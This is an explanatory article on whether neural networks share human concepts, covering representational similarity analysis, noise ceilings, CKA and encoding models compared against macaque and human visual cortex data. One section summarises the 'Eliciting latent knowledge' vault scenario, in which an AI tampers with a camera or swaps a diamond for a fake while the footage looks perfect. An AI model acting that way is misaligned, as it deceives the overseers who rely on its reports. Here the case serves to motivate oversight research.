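# Do neural networks share human concepts? Evidence from visual neuroscience

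## What is being compared, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting a very large number of internal weights until its errors on examples become small. Because nobody writes down the intermediate steps, researchers have to study the finished network much as they study a brain, by presenting something and recording the activity that follows. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have presented the same images to networks and to people or monkeys and asked how far the two kinds of activity correspond. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and they list five other names for it in cognitive science,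 neuroscience and machine learning. Some researchers only measure this agreement, while others fit both systems into a common space or retrain one system to resemble the other.

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input evokes in a network layer or a brain area. A concept is a grouping, such as "dog" or "graspable", that a system uses to sort, predict or act. An ontology is the whole set of concepts with which a system models the world. Experiments record representations, but the question that matters for overseeing AI is whether networks share human concepts. Drawing conclusions about concepts from representations requires a further argument.

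Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets out what that argument requires. A concept lets its owner decide which things fall under it and do things with it. A child who has learned addition can solve new sums, though perhaps only with positive numbers, so people can learn a concept to different degrees. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. A unit that only becomes active for dogs meets just the first condition. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He concludes from the machine-learning literature, without looking at brains, that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

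### From a picture to a list of numbers

A network receives a colour photograph as numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each value from a small patch of the image by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero.

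Suppose a unit receives two neighbouring pixels, with weights of −1 and +1. A dark pixel (0) followed by a bright one (1) gives an activation of 1. Bright followed by dark gives −1, which becomes 0, and two equal pixels also give 0. The unit therefore responds only to a dark-to-bright edge. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a map of where such edges occur. It does this with many different sets of weights in parallel. The next layer takes those maps as input, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations.

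A layer's representation of an image is a long list of numbers, made up of all the layer's activations in a fixed order. VGG, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 3.2 million activations in its first layer and 4,096 in the last layer before its output, so the choice of layer matters a good deal. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* uses VGG's sixth layer to predict the responses of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex. Transformers, the other common design, process an image as a set of patches, but each of their layers also gives a list of activations. Researchers usually compare whole lists rather than single entries. This is reasonable because Freiesleben finds the evidence that individual units stand for individual concepts very weak.

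### The same picture in the brain

In a primate's brain the photograph sets off activity along the ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition. The chain starts in V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, runs through V2 and V4 and ends in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Each neuron responds to light from a limited region of the visual field, its receptive field, and these regions grow along the way. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives typical sizes of 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

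The features that neurons respond to also change from area to area. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes a sequence in which a V1 neuron prefers an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, some V4 neurons prefer a certain curvature in an object's outline, and IT neurons can respond to complex shapes. Unlike V1 neurons, IT neurons also keep their preferences when the object moves or changes size, so *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* treats IT as the better basis for recognising objects. Within the ventral stream, activity in late IT best separates object categories, so most claims about shared concepts concern late IT or its human counterpart, the ventral temporal cortex. According to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, that region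 in almost everyone contains separate patches that prefer faces, written words and places.

The timing of neural responses supports the picture of visual areas as a chain. In *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 8,794 visually responsive units (signals that each come from one neuron or a few neighbouring ones) in V1, V2 and V4 while two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs, and compared them with earlier recordings from IT. Responses began earliest in V1 and latest in IT. The layers of a convolutional network matched this order, with early layers best predicting responses in V1 and V2 and deep layers best predicting those in IT.

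### What fMRI and electrodes record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can be used on healthy people and covers the whole brain. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity. The main signal peaks four to five seconds after the stimulus (*Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*), long after the first wave of activity through the ventral stream has ended. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and records one reading for each. *A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* estimates that a piece of V1 the size of a typical voxel contains about 300,000 to 500,000 neurons. Quite different changes among those neurons can produce the same reading, so voxel readings alone cannot show how single neurons behave. *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting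 Results in Computational Neuroimaging* makes this point in criticizing some of the more ambitious uses of fMRI.

Even the link between blood oxygen and neural activity is less secure than researchers long assumed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) found in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant signal change. That figure is disputed. The effect was most marked in the default mode network, which lies outside the ventral stream.

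fMRI offers breadth in return. The Natural Scenes Dataset is commonly used to test networks. According to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions, with three showings planned for each photograph. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres on a side.

Electrodes record the electrical spikes of neurons directly, with millisecond precision. Surgeons rarely have reason to implant them in a human brain, so most such data come from macaques. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports on 78 units in five epilepsy patients, who had the electrodes for medical reasons. In *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the responses of two macaques to more than 25,000 photographs in the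 visual areas V1, V4 and IT. They used 15 grids of electrodes, and each electrode picked up the pooled spikes of the neurons around its tip. Most photographs appeared once, for a fifth of a second, while a test set of 100 appeared 30 times each, according to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*.

Electrodes sample only a few small pieces of cortex. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* notes that surgeons tend to place grids where access is easy, in the middle and rear of IT rather than at its far end. Even so, *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* reports that a few hundred neurons in the macaque's face patches are enough to accurately reconstruct the face the animal was viewing. These recordings come from macaques, however, and the question here is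 about human concepts. Bao (2026), in *Triple-N dataset*, used fMRI to guide dense probes to chosen parts of macaque IT and compared the results with human scans for the same photographs. The two species' representations corresponded in some respects and diverged in others, so a close match to macaque IT does not establish that a network matches a person.

### The noise ceiling

Two recordings of a person's brain activity in response to the same photograph will differ, because the neurons, the blood supply and the instrument all add noise. A model that works from the image alone can't predict this noise, which limits how well it can score. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. Without it, a raw score is hard to interpret, since a correlation of 0.45 could come from a poor model or from a good model and noisy data.

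Suppose an experimenter measures one voxel's response to a large set of images, showing each image three times and averaging the three responses. The part of the response that depends on the image has a variance of 1 across the set, and noise adds a variance of 3 to each measurement. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by three, so the averages have a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. A model that perfectly predicted the noise-free response to every image would explain 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, of the variance in the averages. Its correlation with them would be the square root of 0.5, about 0.71.

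The general rule has the same form. With n showings, the highest possible share of explained variance is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n),

and the highest possible correlation is the square root of that share, which is how Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it. Thirty showings in place of three would raise the ceiling in the example to 91 per cent of variance and a correlation of 0.95. The ceiling describes a dataset as much as a brain area.

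Researchers often confuse the two numbers. If the experimenter repeated the whole study and correlated the first set of averages with the second, the result would be 0.5. A perfect model would reach 0.71 because its predictions contain no noise, whereas both sets of averages do. The 0.5 equals the highest share of variance a model could explain, but because it is itself a correlation, it is easily mistaken for the highest correlation a model could reach. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reviews the literature and concludes that this misreading is the most common interpretation. It makes models look better than they are. A model with a correlation of 0.45 would seem to have reached 90 per cent of the maximum, when it has reached 64 per cent of the highest possible correlation and explained only about 40 per cent of the explainable variance.

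Even with correct arithmetic, some of the problem remains, because researchers cannot observe the noise-free signal and must estimate the ceiling. Maier and colleagues worked out how the usual estimators behave and checked the results against simulations and real recordings. Each estimator can come out too low in some settings, which makes a model look closer to fully explaining the signal than it is. One common estimator does so when the response itself changes between repeats, as happens when researchers treat different people as repeats.

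### The guarded diamond

Such scores matter to people responsible for an AI system because of a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains with an imaginary vault. The vault holds a diamond, and an AI operates its sensors and machinery because they are too complicated for people to operate. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that the camera would show afterwards. People judge which predicted footage looks good, a model learns to reproduce their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage the model rates highest.

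People can't follow some of these action sequences. One of those may replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The footage would look perfect in either case. But if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show, something inside it must reflect the tampering. The people in charge want to be able to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that information.

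The predictor may represent the world in different categories from ours. This is called an ontology mismatch, and it means people cannot use the AI's knowledge until someone translates it. For example, a person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor might record what occupies each point in space. This translation is simple, because someone can search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's options matches its location. Other cases could be much harder. Christiano and colleagues mention an AI that models atoms where people think of solid objects, which they consider a useful illustration but unlikely to happen. They also mention an AI that forecasts society from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about what they call "messy" mismatches, where people would not recognise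 the AI's internal categories as abstractions at all.

Christiano and colleagues assume that a correct translation exists, good enough for straightforward questions about the physical world, and that a capable AI could work it out without great difficulty. Even a physics of vibrating strings, for example, describes a universe with tables and apples in it. So they are not worried about an AI that has no concept of a diamond. They ask how to find the translation and get the AI to report it, when training may equally well reward answers that people would believe whether or not they are true.

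How far real networks' concepts are from ours is an empirical question, which the three authors left open in 2021. They wrote that large language models might think mostly in concepts like ours, or might do some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien". One way to look for evidence is to compare networks with measurements of human brains, or at least primate ones. This evidence is mostly about recognising objects in photographs, and "dog" is a much easier concept than "the camera is showing what is really in the room".

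### Four things a match can mean

"The concepts match" can stand for four different claims, and evidence for one of them may be worth little as evidence for another.

*Shared information* means that the same facts are present in both systems. A researcher might test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, and find that both the network's activity and the brain's reveal whether a picture contains a dog. This is a weak claim, because the raw pixels contain that information too. The claim is somewhat stronger when a very simple readout is enough. Encoding models, which fit a usually linear map from network activations to brain responses, test something close to this. In the vault example, assuming that a correct translation exists grants shared information about the diamond but does not remove the difficulty.

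*Shared similarity* means that both systems treat the same things as alike. For example, each system's response to a dog is closer to its response to a wolf than to its response to a bus. Representational similarity analysis tests this by measuring how much each system's responses differ between the two images in every pair, then correlating the two sets of measurements. Systems can share information without sharing similarity, because a few activations could reliably indicate "dog" while the overall pattern depended mostly on the background colour.

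Two systems have *shared dimensions* when the same properties determine which things they treat as similar. Two systems might both separate animals from tools, one by whether the thing is alive and the other by whether it is rounded and furry. In ordinary photographs those properties occur together, so the two groupings match. It can also be unclear which properties brains use to group objects. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* reports that, in one population of macaque IT neurons, shape explained the grouping of objects better than category did, and faces fell inside larger clusters of big, round things. Those recordings did not target the face patches, so the result may not hold for IT as a whole.

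*Shared use* means that both systems apply the concept in the same way, including to new cases. It covers Freiesleben's second condition, that changing the representation changes what the system does, and adds that the changes must be the ones we would expect from a person with the concept. Suppose a network's pattern of activity for "diamond" also applies to a good glass copy. Its answers would agree with a jeweller's while the vault held only real diamonds, but would be wrong once a thief swapped one for a copy. An overseer needs shared use more than any of the other three, and a test on familiar photographs cannot establish it. Shared use does not require a perfect score on the others, since two people can use the word "dog" identically and still disagree about which breeds look alike.

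## How does representational similarity analysis work, and what can mislead it?

It is hard to compare a network with a brain because nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. A network layer may have thousands of activations and a scan of IT a few hundred voxel readings, with no common order. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a way round this in *Representational similarity analysis*. Their method, known as RSA, measures how each system's response changes from one image to another and compares only those changes, so individual units and neurons don't have to be matched. It tests whether images that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other.

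### From responses to a score

The experimenter shows the same images to both systems and records a pattern of activity for each image, then measures how much every pair of patterns differs within each system. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. This is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites, according to a guide from MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge.

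Suppose three units respond to a dog with activations of 1, 2 and 3, to a cat with 2, 4 and 6, and to a truck with 3, 2 and 1. The dog and cat patterns correlate perfectly, so their dissimilarity is 0, even though the cat produced twice the activity. The dog and truck patterns have a correlation of −1 and a dissimilarity of 2. Ignoring the overall strength of a response is often convenient, but it can mislead. If two images barely excite a brain area, their patterns are almost pure noise and roughly uncorrelated, so the images get a dissimilarity near 1 even though the activity doesn't distinguish them.

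Researchers put the dissimilarities for all pairs of images into a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It has one row and one column for each image, and it is symmetric about a diagonal of zeros. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), the table is useful because it shows which distinctions between stimuli a population of neurons represents and which it does not. Because every RDM for the same images has the same rows and columns, researchers can compare data from a person and a macaque, or from a scanner and an electrode. They can also build an RDM from people's own judgements of similarity.

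The last step is to correlate the two RDMs, using each pair of images once. Researchers often correlate ranks, because the raw sizes of dissimilarities depend on the instrument. Here is an invented example with four images:

| Pair | Brain | Brain rank | Network | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| dog–car | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| dog–truck | 0.80 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
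| cat–car | 0.85 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 0.95 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |
| car–truck | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |

The ranks differ by one place for two of the six pairs and match for the rest. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs. Here that is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

Most of this apparent agreement comes from the distinction between animals and vehicles. A much cruder network that distinguishes only those two categories would give dog–cat and car–truck the same low dissimilarity and the other four pairs the same high one. Its rank correlation with the brain would still be 0.83. When the images fall into a few well-separated groups, a network can score well without capturing how the members of a group differ.

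### The first comparisons with deep networks

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA to compare 37 model representations with human fMRI and macaque electrode recordings. The stimuli were 96 colour images of isolated objects, although macaque data existed for only 92. Most of the models came from older work in neuroscience and computer vision, but one was a deep convolutional network trained to classify photographs using 1.2 million labelled examples.

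The deep network matched IT best, and its later layers did better than its earlier ones. Many of the older models had small but statistically significant correlations with IT. But the ones trained without labels did not group human and animal faces in a single cluster or reproduce the sharp division between animate and inanimate things that is prominent in IT. The deep network showed these groupings better, though still less strongly than IT. None of its layers reached the noise ceiling for the human data, though the last two layers tested came close.

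Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then tried to close the gap by altering the network's representation. They trained simple classifiers on its features to distinguish animate from inanimate things, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. They combined the classifiers' outputs with the network's layers and weighted each component to best fit the human RDM. On images left out of the fitting, the combination reached the estimated ceiling.

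The paper describes this combined model as fully explaining the IT data, but that claim is about what can be built from the network's features. The unaltered network grouped the images by category less strongly than IT does, and the experimenters chose the three divisions because IT was already known to emphasise them. The comparison is also weaker evidence about the role of labels than the paper's title suggests, because the models without labels were mostly much simpler than the deep network. Researchers did not begin testing deep networks trained without labels until later.

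### Right features in the wrong proportions

Reweighting makes such a difference because the squared distance between two patterns is the sum of their squared differences along every direction in which patterns can vary. Averaged over all pairs of images, each direction contributes to the squared distance in proportion to its variance. If background colour accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in a layer and the difference between animals and other things accounts for 10 per cent, the RDM will mostly reflect background colour, even though a simple readout could still pick out the animals without error.

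A low RSA score does not show that a network lacks a distinction the brain makes, and a high score is weak evidence about any distinction that changes the activations only slightly. The second problem is more serious for an overseer, because a network's representation of whether someone has tampered with a camera might account for very little of its activity.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, describe the first situation as having "the right features in the wrong proportions". Their example is two networks that both detect edges at every angle. One divides its units evenly among the angles, while the other has most of its units tuned to one angle because of some quirk of its training. The two networks have the same features but make very different predictions about which images should produce similar responses in V1.

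To find out how much this matters in practice, Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between about 1.2 million and 138 million parameters. They tested each network before training, after training on labelled photographs, and with its features reweighted to fit human IT. To reweight the features, they used a separate set of 3,020 images to find the 100 directions along which each layer varied most. They fitted a weight for each direction, then one for each layer, and scored the result on images and people not used in the fitting.

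Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Reweighting more than doubled the match, improving it by a further 124 per cent. After training and reweighting, all nine networks did equally well. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to name objects does not readily give a network the same balance of features as human IT.

Storrs and colleagues favour the explanation that the nine networks tied because their similarities matter more than their differences. All nine stack many layers of filters that each process a limited part of the image. But the tie could also arise if a test with 62 images and a flexible fit were not sensitive enough to distinguish the networks. Keeping only the 100 strongest directions can also remove a distinction carried by weak activity before the fitting begins.

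The meaning of a published score therefore depends on whether the experimenters reweighted the network's features. Without reweighting, the score measures how well the network's similarity structure matches the brain's. Reweighting uses the brain data to decide which of the network's features should count, so the resulting score is closer to a measure of shared information.

### A significant match can be a small one

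Many papers report an RSA score together with a test of whether it exceeds zero. That test may reveal little about the size of the match, as a 2026 result from a network called CATS Net shows. CATS Net compresses each category of object into a short list of numbers, and this "concept layer" then controls how another part of the network processes an image. Its developers trained 30 copies from different random starting points. They compared the concept layers with fMRI recordings from 26 people who named pictures of 95 objects, and statistically removed whatever the network's input features could explain.

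The mean correlation with the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, the region that includes human IT, was 0.04. The probability of getting a result at least this far above zero by chance was below 0.001, and the standardised effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.70, very large by the usual conventions. Both figures reflect how consistent the 30 copies were. Their average had a standard error of only 0.004, so the correlation was many standard errors above zero despite being tiny. The developers averaged each copy's score over the 26 people before running the test. The test therefore supports the prediction that another copy of CATS Net would also score above zero for these people, but it does not measure how close the match is.

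The concept layer reached roughly a sixth of the estimated noise ceiling, the highest correlation available, which was about 0.25. Other models did not do much better. A standard image-recognition network scored 0.007, and a model built from people's judgements of similarity scored 0.056.

RSA also tends to produce small correlations. Thornton shows in *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small* that the correlation between two distance matrices grows with the square of the correlation between the underlying dimensions. If two systems place images along a dimension in ways that correlate at 0.5, their RDMs will correlate at only about 0.25. By the same rule, an RSA correlation of 0.04 would correspond to about 0.2 on the underlying dimension, and the ceiling of 0.25 to about 0.5. This makes the match look less negligible, though it is still well short of the ceiling.

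Noise can also distort the brain's RDM. It pushes two patterns in random directions, which on average makes them look further apart than they are. If some images produce noisier responses than others, even the order of the dissimilarities can change. A common remedy is to measure the difference between two patterns twice, in separate scanning runs, and multiply the two measurements instead of squaring one. If there is no real difference, positive and negative products cancel out on average. Storrs and colleagues used this kind of distance.

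The order and timing of an experiment can also affect measured similarity. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from fMRI creates spurious structure in the similarity matrix. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so the response to one image overlaps with the response to the next, and two images can appear similar partly because of when they were shown. Careful design and analysis can reduce this problem, but better recordings can't correct problems caused by the choice of images.

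### How unlike systems can produce the same score

The photographs in an experiment usually differ in many ways at once, and two systems may respond to different properties that happen to vary together. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simple example in which each stimulus is a point with two coordinates. One system compares points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between the lines that join each point to the origin.

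In the first set of stimuli, half the points lie around (1, 8) and half around (8, 1). The cluster centres are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems represent points in the same cluster as similar and points in different clusters as dissimilar. Their similarity structures therefore correlate strongly. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect.

In the second set, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). Their centres are still 9.9 units apart, but they now lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. The first system separates the clusters but the second largely does not, so the correlation becomes low. This dependence of the correlation on the choice of stimuli, even when neither system changes, is called the modulation effect.

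Dujmović and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in full-sized networks. They trained one network normally on photographs from ten categories. They trained a second network on the same photographs with a single pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first network's RDM. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified altered photographs perfectly and performed near chance on normal ones. Yet when the photographs included the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was close to the highest possible. Networks trained with pixel positions unrelated to the first network's RDM scored much lower.

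A similar manipulation also produced a match with brain data. Using 3,200 images and recordings from macaque IT, the team trained networks to rely on a small white patch, positioned according to the animals' RDM. These networks matched IT as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. One can reasonably object that the team chose the patch positions to produce this match, and that the macaques never saw the patches. The result shows that a misleading match is possible, but not that it is likely.

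The test on human IT is harder to dismiss because the team did not use the brain data to position the pixels. They followed an ordinary hierarchy of categories, so that the pixels for animate things lay closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces lay closer to each other than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such layouts, the pixel-reading networks correlated with human IT as well as a normally trained network did. Random positions produced a significantly lower score. This is the same problem as with the crude animal-or-vehicle network, but in a realistic setting. Dogs are more like cats than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these properties could produce an RDM with roughly the right hierarchy.

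Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such a confound explains any published match. Their experiments weaken the inference that a network and a brain respond to the same properties because their similarity score is high. They recommend testing on a wider variety of images and running controlled experiments that separate properties which normally go together. Another option is to choose images for which rival models predict different similarities. If a network still matched IT when shape and texture predicted different groupings, that would be stronger evidence of shared properties than a match on more ordinary photographs.

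### Newman's objection

Some researchers would reply that the pattern-by-pattern comparison is too strict. According to holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, so "dog" means what it does because it lies close to "wolf" and far from "bus". If holism is right, two systems with the same similarity structure represent the same things by definition, whatever properties produced the structure. Most neuroscientists implicitly hold the opposing view, externalism, which says that what a representation is about depends on its connection to things in the world.

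In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to relying on structure alone. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's argument that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure. Newman pointed out that if a collection has enough members, then for any given structure, some relation among the members has that structure. Saying only that such a relation exists therefore tells us almost nothing about the collection except how many members it has. Applied to RDMs, the objection is that four coins can have exactly the similarity structure of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck if we simply declare that the distance between the first two coins is 0.2, between the first and third 0.9, and so on.

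The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. A fixed rule calculates the distances in an RDM from recorded activity, so nobody can choose them at will. The distances also affect later processing, because another brain area or a later layer can tell two images apart when their patterns are far apart relative to the noise, but not when they are too close together. Two RDMs could fail to match, so a match is informative. As a second safeguard, the experimenter knows which image produced each pattern and uses this to line up the two RDMs image by image.

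This reply answers the objection that RSA is trivial, but not the problem posed by the mimic effect. The pixel-reading networks had real distances, calculated by the same rule and matched image by image, yet they classified photographs by a feature no person would use. Holism does not solve this problem either. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the match between two systems can change with the images used to test them, so a holist would still have to say which set of images should be used to determine meaning.

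### Matching without labels

In a stricter test, a computer searches for the pairing of rows that makes the two RDMs agree best, without any information about which rows belong together. If it pairs dog with dog and cat with cat, the similarity structure alone was detailed enough to identify the items.

The method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Optimal transport originally concerned the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another, and here the computer "ships" items from one system to the other. Write D(i, j) for the dissimilarity of items i and j in the brain, E(k, l) for that of items k and l in the network, and T(i, k) for the share of brain item i that goes to network item k. The computer looks for the T that minimises the sum of

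(D(i, j) − E(k, l))² × T(i, k) × T(j, l)

over all combinations of items, while making sure that every item is fully shipped and every destination exactly filled. A pairing is cheap if items that are close together in one system go to items that are about equally close together in the other.

The four images from the earlier example allow only 24 one-to-one pairings, few enough to check by hand. If we count each pair of images once, the correct pairing has a total mismatch of 0.083. The lowest total is 0.048, and it belongs to a wrong pairing that matches the brain's dog and cat with the network's car and truck, and the brain's car and truck with the network's dog and cat. This pairing fits better because dog and cat are the closest pair in the brain, whereas car and truck are the closest pair in the network. Its rank correlation is 0.94, exactly the same as for the correct pairing. A score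 that looked like strong evidence of agreement is therefore equally compatible with a system that has animals and vehicles swapped.

Larger sets of images usually contain fewer such near-symmetries, because each image has many more distances that must match. But the best pairing is also much harder to find. For 92 images there are more than 10¹⁴² possible one-to-one pairings, so the computer starts from many initial guesses and improves each one step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best pairing.

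Passing this test is stronger evidence than a high RSA score on the same images, because a coarse division into groups isn't enough to identify individual items. But it is still only evidence about similarity, and two systems that relied on different properties could pass if those properties varied together closely enough across the whole set.

### CKA and Procrustes measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA often used to compare networks, starts from similarities instead of dissimilarities. In its simplest form, one subtracts each unit's average activation, then multiplies the patterns for two images entry by entry and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair of images gives a table for each system, and CKA measures how close the two tables are to being proportional. RSA gives the same result as CKA if it uses a particular distance measure and corrects for the way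 errors in an RDM are related.

Procrustes measures compare the response patterns directly. They treat each system's responses as a cloud of points, one for each image, and rotate or reflect one cloud until it matches the other as closely as possible. The score depends on the remaining mismatch. Like CKA, these measures ignore which unit carries which part of the pattern. Reweighting lets the experimenter stretch some directions and shrink others, but Procrustes measures do not.

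In practice, CKA and Procrustes scores differ mainly in how they treat weak directions. Suppose 90 per cent of a network's variance lies along one direction and 10 per cent along another, and the second direction is deleted in a copy of the network. CKA between the original and the copy is 0.99, while a Procrustes score, scaled so that 1 also means identical, is 0.95. CKA in effect squares each direction's share of the variance, which leaves the weaker one with little influence. This is one reason different measures can rank the same models differently. Both scores are high, yet if the deleted direction were the one that separated real diamonds from glass imitations, the second network could no longer tell them apart.

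## What does it mean when a network predicts brain activity?

An encoding model is a formula that translates a network's activations into brain responses, whereas RSA compares the two systems without translating between them. Researchers fit the formula on one set of images and test it on another. When a paper reports that a network "predicts" a brain area, it usually means that such a formula predicted the area's responses to the new images well.

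### Fitting the weights

The network's activations form a table, X, with one row for each image and one column for each feature in the chosen layer. The brain responses form a second table, Y, with the same rows and one column for each voxel or neuron. For a single voxel, the encoding model is a list of weights, β, with one weight per feature. The model predicts the voxel's response to an image by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, so the predictions for all the images are Xβ. The network stays fixed, and only β depends on the brain data.

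Choosing the weights only to minimize the squared prediction errors fails when a layer has more features than the experiment has images. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, fitted weights for as many as 147,968 features with only 1,750 images. With so many more features than images, countless sets of weights reproduce the measured responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict responses to new images poorly.

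A hypothetical example shows why. Two features have equal activations on every training image, and the voxel's response always equals that shared value. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the training data perfectly, but so do weights of 100 and −99. For a new image with activations of 1 and 2, the first pair of weights predicts a response of 1.5, and the second predicts −98.

Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. It looks for the β that minimises

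‖Xβ − y‖² + α‖β‖²

where y is the column of Y for that voxel, the double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared entries, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared weights add up to 0.5 for the even pair and 19,801 for the extreme pair, so even a small penalty rules out the extreme pair.

The penalty shrinks the weights of features with weak activations more than those of features with strong ones. If s is the sum of the squared activations along a direction in activation space over the training images, ridge regression multiplies the weight that direction would otherwise have had by s/(s + α). When α is 10, a direction with s = 100 keeps 91 per cent of its weight and a direction with s = 1 keeps 9 per cent. Because s grows as images are added, the model can use a weak feature only if it has enough training data.

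Experimenters usually choose α by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training images, fit the weights to the rest with several values of α, and keep the value that gives the best predictions for the images they held back. For example, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) tried ten values between 1 and 100 million in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*. To get the final score, experimenters correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones on a separate set of test images.

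The last step is to divide the explained variance by the noise ceiling. Some studies skip this step, including those by Güçlü and van Gerven and by Raugel and colleagues, whose scores are plain correlations.

### The first deep-network predictions

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied widely in position, size and orientation, and appeared on unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The team searched for a convolutional network that recognised objects well, using no brain data and different objects and backgrounds from those the macaques saw. They then fitted a linear map from the activations of the resulting four-layer network to the responses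 at each recording site.

The network's top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model tested. The layer below it explained 51.7 per cent in V4, more than either the top or the bottom layer did. The V4 result is more surprising because the search selected networks using only the top layer's output.

To test whether an object's category is enough to predict IT responses well, Yamins and colleagues used a hypothetical model that was given the correct category labels. It predicted IT responses better than chance but much less well than the network, and explained almost nothing in V4. The network's features therefore carried information about IT beyond the category of the object. When the researchers fitted the map on half of the categories, its predictions for the other half still reproduced much of IT's similarity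 structure.

These were large improvements, but about half of the explainable variance in each area remained unexplained.

### Early layers and early areas

Güçlü and van Gerven extended the approach to human fMRI. Their network had eight layers and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The brain recordings came from one person who had viewed 1,870 greyscale images. For each of 25,915 voxels at the back of the brain, they fitted a separate encoding model from each layer and noted which layer predicted the voxel's response best. They kept the 13 per cent of voxels that at least one layer predicted significantly better than chance.

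| Brain area | Average best layer (of 8) | Median correlation on test images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Lateral occipital complex | 4.9 | 0.30 |

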